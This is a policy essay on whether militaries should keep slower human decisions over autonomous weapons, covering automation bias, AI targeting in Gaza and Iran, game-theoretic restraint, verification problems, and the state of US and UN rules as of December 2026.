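The first experiment could include a third group of officers, who would have 20 minutes and receive a message halfway through that the drone had lost its radio link and drifted off course. If the officers with 2 minutes ordered more strikes than those with 20 minutes and no message, haste itself would be the cause. If those two groups ordered similar numbers of strikes and only the officers who received the message ordered fewer, extra time would help mainly when it brought better information.

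## What is gained and lost by keeping a slower human decision?

A human decision point helps when the person has information that the machine lacks, or can get some while the machine waits. An officer who spent a twenty-minute delay looking at the same screen would gain little from it. Waiting can also lose a force ships or even a battle. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends largely on what the machine is about to attack.

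### What can a person add?

AI systems often fail in situations unlike those in their training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest data that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a hypothetical AI border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A soldier who had just been shouted at to stop would probably understand that the shots were a warning.

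However, people can only use the context they have, and the Patriot crews had very little. Kyle Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit, argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that soldiers don't deliberate about each killing anyway. An officer requests artillery fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crew fires. Each person follows a procedure, so Bogosian thinks a machine that followed the same rules would be no worse.

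His example also shows why armies put people in the chain. The fire direction centre can refuse an attack because it may know where friendly troops are when the officer who asked for the attack does not. If software replaced everyone in the chain and used a single map, no check would catch an error in that map.

Delay also gives leaders time to talk to the enemy before their machines retaliate. If A's defences have shot down a stray drone from B, B can explain that the drone lost its radio link. But a government planning a real attack would say the same thing to gain time, so A needs a way to test the explanation. It could ask B to switch off its coastal radars for an hour. This would be a small concession if the drone was really lost, but awkward if B was about to attack.

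#### Do machines make bigger mistakes?

Errors can spread faster among machines because many may run the same software. Suppose interference makes the same false target appear at 100 air-defence batteries. If they all use one program, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that makes it fire at this target, then there is a 1% chance that all 100 batteries fire and a 99% chance that none does. If 100 crews decide separately, and each has a 1% chance of making the mistake, there is almost no chance that they all fire, but a 63% chance that at least one does.

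On average, one battery fires by mistake whether the crews or the software make the decision, but the crews have many small accidents while the software has a rare large one. The crews are therefore safer if only a large mistaken attack would start a war, and the software is safer if a single missile could start one.

Real crews are not fully independent, since they share training and sometimes receive the same faulty warning. But they usually act slowly enough for someone to telephone the other crews after the first mistake. A program is much easier to correct than the habits of 100 crews, because engineers can change it everywhere at once, but they have to find the flaw first.

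Bogosian expects that machines competent enough to replace people in battlefield decisions would probably be at least as good at avoiding errors. That may be true of the average error rate, but the average doesn't show how many weapons would make the same mistake at once.

### Who answers for a wrong attack?

People often defend human control by arguing that someone must answer for a killing. Bogosian replies that when soldiers kill innocent people by mistake, the blame often falls on a commander who set bad procedures. Blame could likewise fall on an engineer who wrote a bad program.

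This problem is larger for wars, because citizens and other states expect a government to explain why it started one. In their introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller warn that a state might be unable to explain its decision if it relied on an AI system whose reasoning nobody could reconstruct. One contributor, Logan, points out that officials normally leave records of their meetings, which investigators can use to hold them to account. AI could replace part of that record with an output that nobody can trace.

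A human decision point does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. The Navy punished nobody for the Vincennes. A human decision point can also put the blame on the wrong person. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, an American strike on an Iranian girls' school in 2026 killed more than 170 people, mainly children, and the Pentagon investigated whether Project Maven, its AI targeting program, had played a role. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If superiors give an officer a minute to approve a target and a record of it that is years out of date, they deserve much of the blame for a mistaken strike.

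Sienknecht, another contributor to the special issue, proposes naming people in advance who will take responsibility for decisions informed by AI, with the help of an oversight body. This would give someone a strong reason to ask, before a war, how much time the officers will have. The same arrangement would work for automatic weapons, so accountability is a weaker argument for keeping a human decision point than it first appears.

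### The chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that people would make a machine-speed force work worse and would also lose control of it. The title refers to an episode of the American sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women must wrap every chocolate on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and stuffing them into their clothes. The supervisor sees that no chocolate has got past them unwrapped and orders the belt to run faster.

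Hill and Gerras predict that sensors and autonomous weapons will require decisions faster than officers can make them. The decisions then queue, and those at the back go out of date. Suppose a system makes a recommendation every 5 seconds and an officer needs 8 seconds to decide on each. After ten minutes, 45 recommendations are waiting, and the newest will wait another six minutes. By then a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour will have moved 6 kilometres.

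Officers would then look for shortcuts. According to the essay, they might approve many recommendations in one batch, accept whatever the AI suggests, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions come to them. Their superiors could still claim that a human was in the loop, even though the machine made most of the choices. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They also suggest that an AI designed to consider risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI designed only to advise.

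The essay is an argument from psychology and contains no measurements of military staff. Its best evidence comes from Israeli officers who used an AI system to choose targets in Gaza and took at least one of these shortcuts. It also cites research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. If officers saw targets selected by an algorithm the same way, the machine's advice could weaken the judgment they were there to provide.

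A military can often reduce the number of decisions each officer has to make in a hurry. It can set its software to make fewer recommendations or assign more officers. It can also let machines shoot down missiles within strict limits and leave officers a small number of larger decisions. Hill and Gerras make a strong case against asking people to approve thousands of small actions in a hurry. They are less persuasive about a single decision to attack another country's airfields, because one decision doesn't have to create a backlog.

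Their objection to bundling also applies to the officer in the earlier drone raid example, who authorised 60 interceptions with one order. It would be more accurate to call his order a delegation and to ask whether its limits were narrow enough.

### How readily do people follow a machine's advice?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

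Participants first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten harder rounds, in which some or all of the aircraft's features were obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

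Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Advice that agrees with someone's first answer gives them no reason to change it, so if the advice disagreed half the time, participants followed it in nearly half of the disagreements.

People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

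Following the advice was sometimes the right choice, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser. The 23% also includes both changes that corrected an error and changes that introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice and received AI advice, the share of changes that were improvements rose with their background in AI, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

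This suggests that training might help, but people with more background in AI may also have differed in other ways. The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn thought soldiers would have no special advantage at this task. Air-defence crews practise far more than five times, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had learned in training to trust the system.

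Another difference from real weapons is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start. This may make the experiment too optimistic. Where there is time, a military could do the same as the experiment and ask officers for their judgment before showing them the computer's.

### How long do people take to approve targets?

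The journalist Yuval Abraham investigated Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), an intelligence officer says that he and his colleagues normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. He called their role a "rubber stamp". According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, before the war the army had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

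According to The Conversation, Israel's military replied that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The figure comes from one officer's memory, and an official rule contradicts it. Nobody has published records of approval times that could settle the matter. But the rule describes what analysts should do, and it's quite possible that officers under pressure did less.

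The Lavender targets were people on a list, so the army could have taken longer over each one than a ship's crew can over a missile seconds away. One officer quoted by Hill and Gerras complained that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through them in 200 hours. At 10 minutes each, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about a month for 25 officers working eight hours a day. The hurry came from the number of people the army wanted to attack and the number of officers it assigned.

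The figures from the 2026 war against Iran measure the pace of the bombing, not how long each approval took. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

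A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers had shared the work, each could have spent over an hour on each target. Planners had also probably chosen many of the targets before the war. The pace is a reason to ask how much checking took place, but we can't tell from the pace alone.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that about 50 to 100 people had once needed six months to plan 1,000 targets, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for 2,000 in two weeks. At 50 hours a week, the work per target would have fallen from at least 65 hours to 3 minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was talking about planning, so others may still have had time to review the targets. But if his claim is even roughly true, the planner can't have studied many of them closely.

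Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The evidence from Gaza supports them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on an approval can catch an obvious mistake, such as a woman on a list of men, but has no time to check whether the rest of the record is true.

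Even more attentive people make mistakes, and a machine can notice things they miss. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had overlooked. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that the ground commander then ordered an attack on it, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers driving home, but the American military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that a person then mistook for a threat.

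### What does a delay cost?

A commander who waits may lose the ship or aircraft he was trying to protect, or the chance to hit a target that moves. According to Newsmax, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claims that a system that destroys a target seconds after finding it, instead of hours, makes an enemy obsolete.

The Iran war gives this view little support. The first day's strikes killed the country's supreme leader. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, maintains that it achieved its military objectives in under 40 days.

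The war shows that a military can strike before its enemy does and still not get what its government wants. It does not show that delay would have helped, because a slower campaign might have failed too. Fast targeting helps most when both sides are hunting each other's weapons, and much less in judging whether an attack will achieve anything.

An enemy that knows about the delay can also exploit it. If B learns that A's officers take ten minutes to approve a counterattack, it can plan raids in which the launchers fire and leave within nine. B could also jam the link between the officers and the weapons, or flood the officers with false targets.

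A can reduce this risk by letting several officers give approval, each over a separate radio link. Automatic rules don't remove the risk either, because B could provoke an automatic response on purpose. An hour's delay is more useful if B's government knows about it, because it then has time to explain an accident and less reason to attack before A retaliates. The delay is dangerous to A mainly if B could destroy most of A's force during that hour.

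### One attack at four levels

Suppose a truck on B's coast fires a missile at one of A's warships, 100 kilometres away. A could shoot down the missile, strike the truck, or attack B's other forces. If the fighting spread and A's sensors indicated a nuclear attack, its leaders might also consider using nuclear weapons. The table gives illustrative times and costs for each response.

| A's response | Time to decide | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of waiting if the threat is real |
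|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down the missile | 10 seconds | A wasted interceptor, or an airliner full of people | The ship and perhaps 300 sailors |
| Strike the truck | 10 minutes, before it drives away | Deaths on B's territory and a reason for B to hit back | The truck may fire again |
| Attack B's airfields and radars | Hours or days | A war that B had not intended | B hides some of its forces or attacks again |
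| Use nuclear weapons | Days with a secure second-strike force, minutes without one | Perhaps millions of deaths, and nuclear retaliation | Little with a secure force, or the loss of the missiles without one |

The costs determine how sure A should be before it acts without waiting. Let W be the cost of a wrong action and C the cost of waiting if the threat is real. If waiting would reveal the truth, acting at once costs A (1 − p) × W on average, where p is the chance that the threat is real, and waiting costs p × C. A should therefore act at once only if

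p > W ÷ (W + C)

If the missile is approaching over an empty sea, W might be 1 and C 100, so A should fire if the missile is more than about 1% likely to be real. For the truck, W might be 40 and C 10, which raises the threshold to 80%. For the airfields, values of 1,000 and 50 raise it to 95%. For nuclear weapons, values of 1,000,000 and 1,000 raise it to 99.9%.

These values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. As the response becomes more severe, the harm from a mistake usually grows much faster than the harm from waiting. A also tends to have more time, so it can find out more before it decides. It might learn in an hour that the truck's crew had fired without orders. That would be irrelevant to shooting down the missile but very important before an attack on B's airfields.

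#### Where the pattern fails

If airliners are nearby, even a few seconds of checking before firing an interceptor can be very valuable. If W for the interceptor rises from 1 to 100, A should be at least 50% sure before firing. A captain in a crowded strait has a much stronger case for keeping a human decision than a captain in the middle of an ocean.

The truck could also be more urgent than the missile. If the truck is ready to fire a second missile at a city that A cannot defend, C might be 1,000 instead of 10, which would lower the threshold from 80% to about 4%. A might then want to delegate authority to strike that kind of launcher within a small area for a few hours.

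A's own weaknesses can also make waiting dangerous. If its aircraft are parked in the open, where B's missiles could destroy them within minutes, A would be tempted to send them to attack B's airfields at once. B might also seize an island and fortify it while A's government argued. The risk of such a seizure might justify deciding within a day, but it hardly justifies letting a computer decide within a second.

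The worst exception is a nuclear force that cannot survive an attack. If A would lose its missiles by waiting, C might be 500,000 instead of 1,000, which would lower the threshold from 99.9% to 67%. A mistake would be as disastrous as before, but A's leaders would have a reason to act on much weaker evidence. Moving the missiles to submarines would restore the higher threshold.

Whether to keep a slower human decision depends on the response, not on the incoming weapon. Shooting down a nuclear missile belongs in the first row of the table, because a mistake may waste only an interceptor, while a city could be destroyed if the defence waits. A government could reasonably automate that defence while requiring human approval for even a conventional strike on B's coast.

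#### Would a person really decide on war?

Governments have largely rejected automatic nuclear launch, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to launch. Erskine and Miller think human control is necessary but not enough. A president may have the final say while nearly everything he knows about the attack comes from AI systems he cannot check. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may use different systems and give him conflicting assessments during a crisis.

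In the special issue, Vold argues that AI advice could improve such decisions by helping leaders picture a situation and compare their options, and by reducing the effects of fatigue. Renic fears that leaders who rely on it will fail to develop the moral and political wisdom that decisions about war require. Both could be right about different uses. Software that warns a tired president that two reports come from the same radar would help him think, but he might stop thinking for himself if software gave him only a single recommended strike.

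### How can automation buy time for a human decision?

Leaders have longer to decide whether to retaliate if their forces can survive without retaliating immediately. An automated defence can therefore give leaders time to decide about a larger attack themselves, even though no person approves each interception.

Suppose A has a base with 40 aircraft and needs at least 20 of them to retaliate. B attacks every six hours with 20 missiles, and each missile that gets through destroys one aircraft. If officers must approve every interception, the defence stops half the missiles and A loses 10 aircraft per raid. A has 20 left after the second raid, so its leaders have until the third raid, 12 hours after the first, to decide whether to retaliate.

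If an automatic defence stops 90% of the missiles, A loses only 2 aircraft per raid. It still has 20 after the tenth raid, and the eleventh comes 60 hours after the first. Automating the decisions that take seconds gives the leaders two more days to decide whether to retaliate. They could use the time to examine wreckage and find out whether B's government ordered the attacks.

The defence would need at least 180 interceptors to stop that many missiles in ten raids. With only 60, it would run out during the fourth raid, and the leaders might be worse off than they had expected. They should therefore know both how well the defence is working and how long it will last.

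Automation can also speed up the delivery of information. According to The Washington Institute, the head of the US Air Force's special operations command said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But aircrews gain no time to think if the military then expects them to attack 20 minutes sooner.

The arrangement works only if the automatic defence cannot start a larger attack. A's program might be allowed to shoot at anything approaching the base but need a separate human order to fire at B's territory. A should build the restriction into the launchers as well as the software, for example by giving the automatic system only interceptors that can't reach B's coast. If A connected the defence to its long-range missiles and let it fire at the source of each raid, A's leaders would lose the 60 hours the defence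 had gained them.

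## How could a slower human decision survive military competition?

A government that wants sixty hours to decide may face a rival whose machines decide at once. Robert Work asked how the United States would respond to a rival whose machines made faster but worse decisions. It could match that speed for interception. Retaliation is harder, because if one country's machines hit back within seconds, the other's generals may fear that waiting for a person to decide will lose them the battle, even if those machines often hit the wrong target.

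Whether A should copy B depends on how much the extra speed is worth and how much an accidental war would cost.

### The restraint game

Suppose A and B can each either *restrain* themselves, by requiring a person to approve any counterattack, or *automate*, by letting machines counterattack without approval. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 0.

A side that automates alone gains a military edge worth 40, and the other side loses 40. But automation also makes an accidental war more likely. Such a war would cost each side 1,000, and the chance of one is 1% if one side automates and 3% if both do, because two programs can set each other off. The added risk therefore costs each side 10 in the first case and 30 in the second. If both automate, neither has an edge. A's results are:

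| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0 | −50 |
| A automates | 30 | −30 |

A does better by automating whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and get −30, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Neither side can put much trust in a promise of restraint, because the other would gain by breaking it.

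The edge may be worth much less than 40. If A wants nothing that B has and only fears being attacked, winning a fast clash might be worth 5. Automating alone then gives A −5, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both restrain. If A restrains alone, it still gets −50. Each side now prefers to restrain if the other does, which makes this an *assurance game*. Restraint therefore depends on trust, and with these figures A should restrain only if it is more than 80% sure that B will.

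The two games differ in whether being the only side to automate is worth the added risk of accidental war. Nobody can measure that risk, so two governments with the same weapons could think they were playing different games. If A's generals believed the chance of accidental war was 0.1% rather than 1%, even an edge of 5 would make automation look worthwhile.

A also cannot easily tell what B has done. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS article by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says that no country has fielded a weapon that is autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. But it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. It concludes that the United States should start experimenting now, in its own exercises. The United States could do this and still require human approval in a real crisis, but a rival watching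 the exercises might assume that it had dropped that requirement.

A can also change the game without B's help. If A's forces could survive a fast attack well enough that A lost only 15 from B's edge, A would get −25 by restraining itself alone, compared with −30 if it automated too. A government that valued its own edge at 5 would then do best to restrain itself whatever B did. This is probably the most useful answer to Work's question, because it does not depend on trusting the rival.

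A could also build an automatic mode and leave it switched off. It would then be at a disadvantage only for as long as it took to notice that B had automated and to switch on its own system. But B would see that A had the system, and if A began switching it on during a crisis, B could easily take this for preparation to attack, as governments did with mobilisation in 1914.

### What can a state do alone?

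A commander can delegate only narrow authority to autonomous weapons. Drones guarding a harbour, for example, might be allowed to attack only uncrewed boats within 10 kilometres of the harbour, and only until dawn. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator.

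The drawback is that B may discover the limits and keep its boats 11 kilometres away. Jamming is also a problem, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to determine whether it is still inside the permitted area. A can program the drone to stop attacking when this happens, but then B can disable it with a jammer. In a long war, the limits are most likely to fail because officers renew permissions out of habit. If a permission lasts six hours, officers must renew it 120 times in a month, and by the end they may be giving it little thought.

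A can also automate interception and leave retaliation to people. The enemy's launchers can then keep firing while officers decide. If 10 trucks each fire 4 missiles every ten minutes, A uses 120 interceptors during a half-hour delay, at one per missile. Commanders seeing their stocks run down will ask for permission to let the machines hit the trucks too. They would have a reasonable military case, so this restriction might not last.

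The Pentagon has recently tried to speed up its defences without changing the rules for using them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Lawyers should finish reviewing each weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. These changes should get interceptors to soldiers sooner, but they also leave less time to find a mistake such as the Patriot's overly broad definition of an anti-radar missile.

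A third measure is a pause before each wider use of force. A might require 10 minutes before its first strike on a launcher, an hour before any attack on airfields, and six hours before an attack near B's capital. Together, these pauses would put just over seven hours between the first interception and an attack near the capital. Unlike the trading pause of 2010, this one stops only A, so A needs defences that can hold out until it ends. People also need tasks during the pause. One officer could telephone B while another checked the alarm against a different set of sensors.

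The pause protects A from its own machines and from hasty subordinates, but not from a leader determined to attack, because whoever has the authority to create the pause can usually cancel it. Requiring two senior people to agree before skipping it would help a little.

A force can wait for a human decision only if it can survive the first attack and still retaliate. Suppose country A needs 50 aircraft to retaliate, and country B's first attack would destroy 60% of A's aircraft. A must then own 125. If concrete shelters cut the loss to 20%, A needs only 63, so the shelters are worth building if they cost less than 62 aircraft. But spare aircraft and empty shelters look wasteful in peacetime, and a finance ministry may cut them long before they are needed. B might also develop a weapon that penetrates the concrete. And if A buys 125 aircraft instead of building shelters, B may see a force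 large enough to attack with.

### What can rivals agree on?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline costs very little, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. A hotline also cannot stop an exchange that grows a hundredfold in 26 seconds. It is useful before an incident, when B can warn A that it has lost control of a drone, and during any pause after the first shots.

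In their 2021 report *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, partly modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the 1972 agreement, ships may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, and captains use agreed signals to show what they are doing. The two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents. The agreement was easier to accept because it did not limit how many ships either side could have.

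An agreement for drones could set the distance they must keep from foreign ships and specify what each side may do with a drone that has lost its link. It might also give such drones a distress code. In the invented clash across the narrow sea, B's drifting patrol drone could have transmitted the code, and A's software could then have held its fire or called an officer. B could abuse the code by sending it from attacking drones. A could limit the damage by programming its defences to accept the code from one or two drones at a time, but not from fifty.

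The 1972 agreement relied on captains who could interpret an unusual situation. A program follows only the parts of an agreement that its programmers have coded, and the two sides' programmers may interpret the same sentence differently. The two sides would have to test the signals together in peacetime, which is possible because a distress code reveals much less than the rest of the software.

Governments could also keep automated weapons away from a border. If each side left 50 kilometres free of them, a drone flying at 200 kilometres per hour would need half an hour to cross the 100-kilometre gap, but the fast missile from the earlier examples would cross it in under two minutes. Such a zone would therefore protect much better against slow machines than fast ones. Egypt and Israel have accepted limits on forces in and near the Sinai since their peace treaty of 1979, and international observers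 check that both countries comply.

A zone of this width would leave people who live near the border less protected. Seoul is within about 50 kilometres of North Korea, so South Korea would have to move its automated defences away from the capital they are supposed to protect. An agreement could exempt short-range interceptors and exclude only weapons that can reach the other side, but governments would then have to agree on which drones count as interceptors.

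### Why is restraint hard to verify?

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the step where a person approves an attack may be only a few lines of software. A government could let foreign inspectors read those lines, then install a different version as soon as they left.

Random inspections do not solve the problem. If B owned 10,000 drones and had altered 1% of them, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered drone. They would find none if B waited until the day after the inspection and then altered all 10,000.

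In the assurance game, though, verification does not have to be perfect. A needed to be more than 80% sure of B's restraint. Suppose A starts out 60% sure, and an inspection has an even chance of catching B if B is cheating. One clean inspection raises A's confidence to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 86%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would help only if B expected to lose something from being caught.

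Inspectors will do better checking features that nobody can change quickly, such as where launchers are and how far their missiles can fly. If B's automatic defences have only short-range interceptors, and its long-range missiles are at a separate base with no data link to the defences, new software cannot easily connect the two. Engineers could also build the human decision into a physical switch on the launcher, although inspectors would need to look inside the launcher to check that nothing bypassed the switch.

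In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. For each attack, the military would store the video and the operator's order and seal the record with a short code computed from it. If someone later challenged the attack, the military could give investigators the record, and they could recompute the code to check that nobody had altered it. The military could still fake a record before sealing it. A genuine record would show that an officer had approved the attack, but not whether he had thought about it. The method also requires a government willing to open its records to investigators, and governments are least likely to do that just after a clash.

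### What do the rules require in December 2026?

#### The American directive

American forces still operate under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, as far as the public record shows. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can come before the weapon is switched on, and the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. The directive binds the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. It does not cover mines or cyber weapons, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, so it would not restrain software that retaliated by breaking into an attacker's computers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

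Allied standards are just as flexible. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American wording with Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases sets a minimum time for a decision, so an officer with ten seconds to decide might satisfy any of them.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive, but no revision seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive and requires that military AI be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition describes human supervision more than a human decision point, and it does not specify how quickly anyone must be able to act. Meanwhile, the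 Pentagon has been preparing its new command for autonomous warfare, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the next steps on 2 December.

Bondar and Mande want the update to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon. People usually apply the directive to the drone or missile that hits the target, but a command program might choose the target and send a simple drone to destroy it. CSIS therefore proposes that the definition include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This matters for escalation because a program that commands hundreds of launchers could widen a conflict much faster than one drone could. They also want the military to adopt such software quickly, so their proposal would bring more systems under review without necessarily slowing any of them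 down.

Written rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The division that teaches them had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, but the staffing problem affects the whole department.

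#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to restrict how the military uses its product. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company setting limits on military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons in the future. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

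In its June memorandum, the White House took the Pentagon's side on the general question without naming any company. It told agencies to ensure that no supplier can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

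A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard because it covers only that company's models, and the military can buy others. It might still be a useful warning, since the company that built a model may know more about how it fails than the officers who want to use it.

#### Nuclear weapons and the channel with China

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political statement, not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check compliance. It covers only that decision, so either country could use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response without contradicting it, and it does not apply to conventional weapons.

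American policy on this point has become less clear. The June memorandum rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to remove people from steps critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The June memorandum also called for new rules and a classified annex, which may contain a similar ban. Separately, Congress declared in a December 2024 law that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

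In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel gives officials a way to explain an accident, but it does not limit what either country's machines may do. As the balloon showed, it is useful only if both governments are willing to talk during a crisis.

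#### The United Nations

Most governments say they want more than this. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that one of the Assembly's committees approved another in October 2026, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross says 163 states support its call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, but they show that a treaty would have wide support, at least among states that do not lead in these weapons.

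The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The members gave a group of government experts two years to work on an instrument. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference,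 said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that the states would first write a text and then decide whether all, some or none of it should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, but campaigners said the mandate was watered down. For now, the mandate commits governments to two more years of work and does not restrict any weapons.

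Even a binding agreement might do little about push-button war. The debate in Geneva is mostly about the laws of war, which already apply to autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions. An automatic strike on a lone military radar in a desert could satisfy all of these and still start a war. A rule against escalation would need to cover what a machine may do after someone attacks it and how long it must wait for a person to decide.

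Some observers and former military officials think governments should be ready to leave the convention's consensus process and write a treaty elsewhere, according to InfoCom, a Greek news site. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Both treaties have more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. If a country joined a similar treaty on autonomous weapons and an armed rival did not, the country would be restraining itself alone, a loss of 50 in the example. It would be wise to build its shelters and spare radars before signing.
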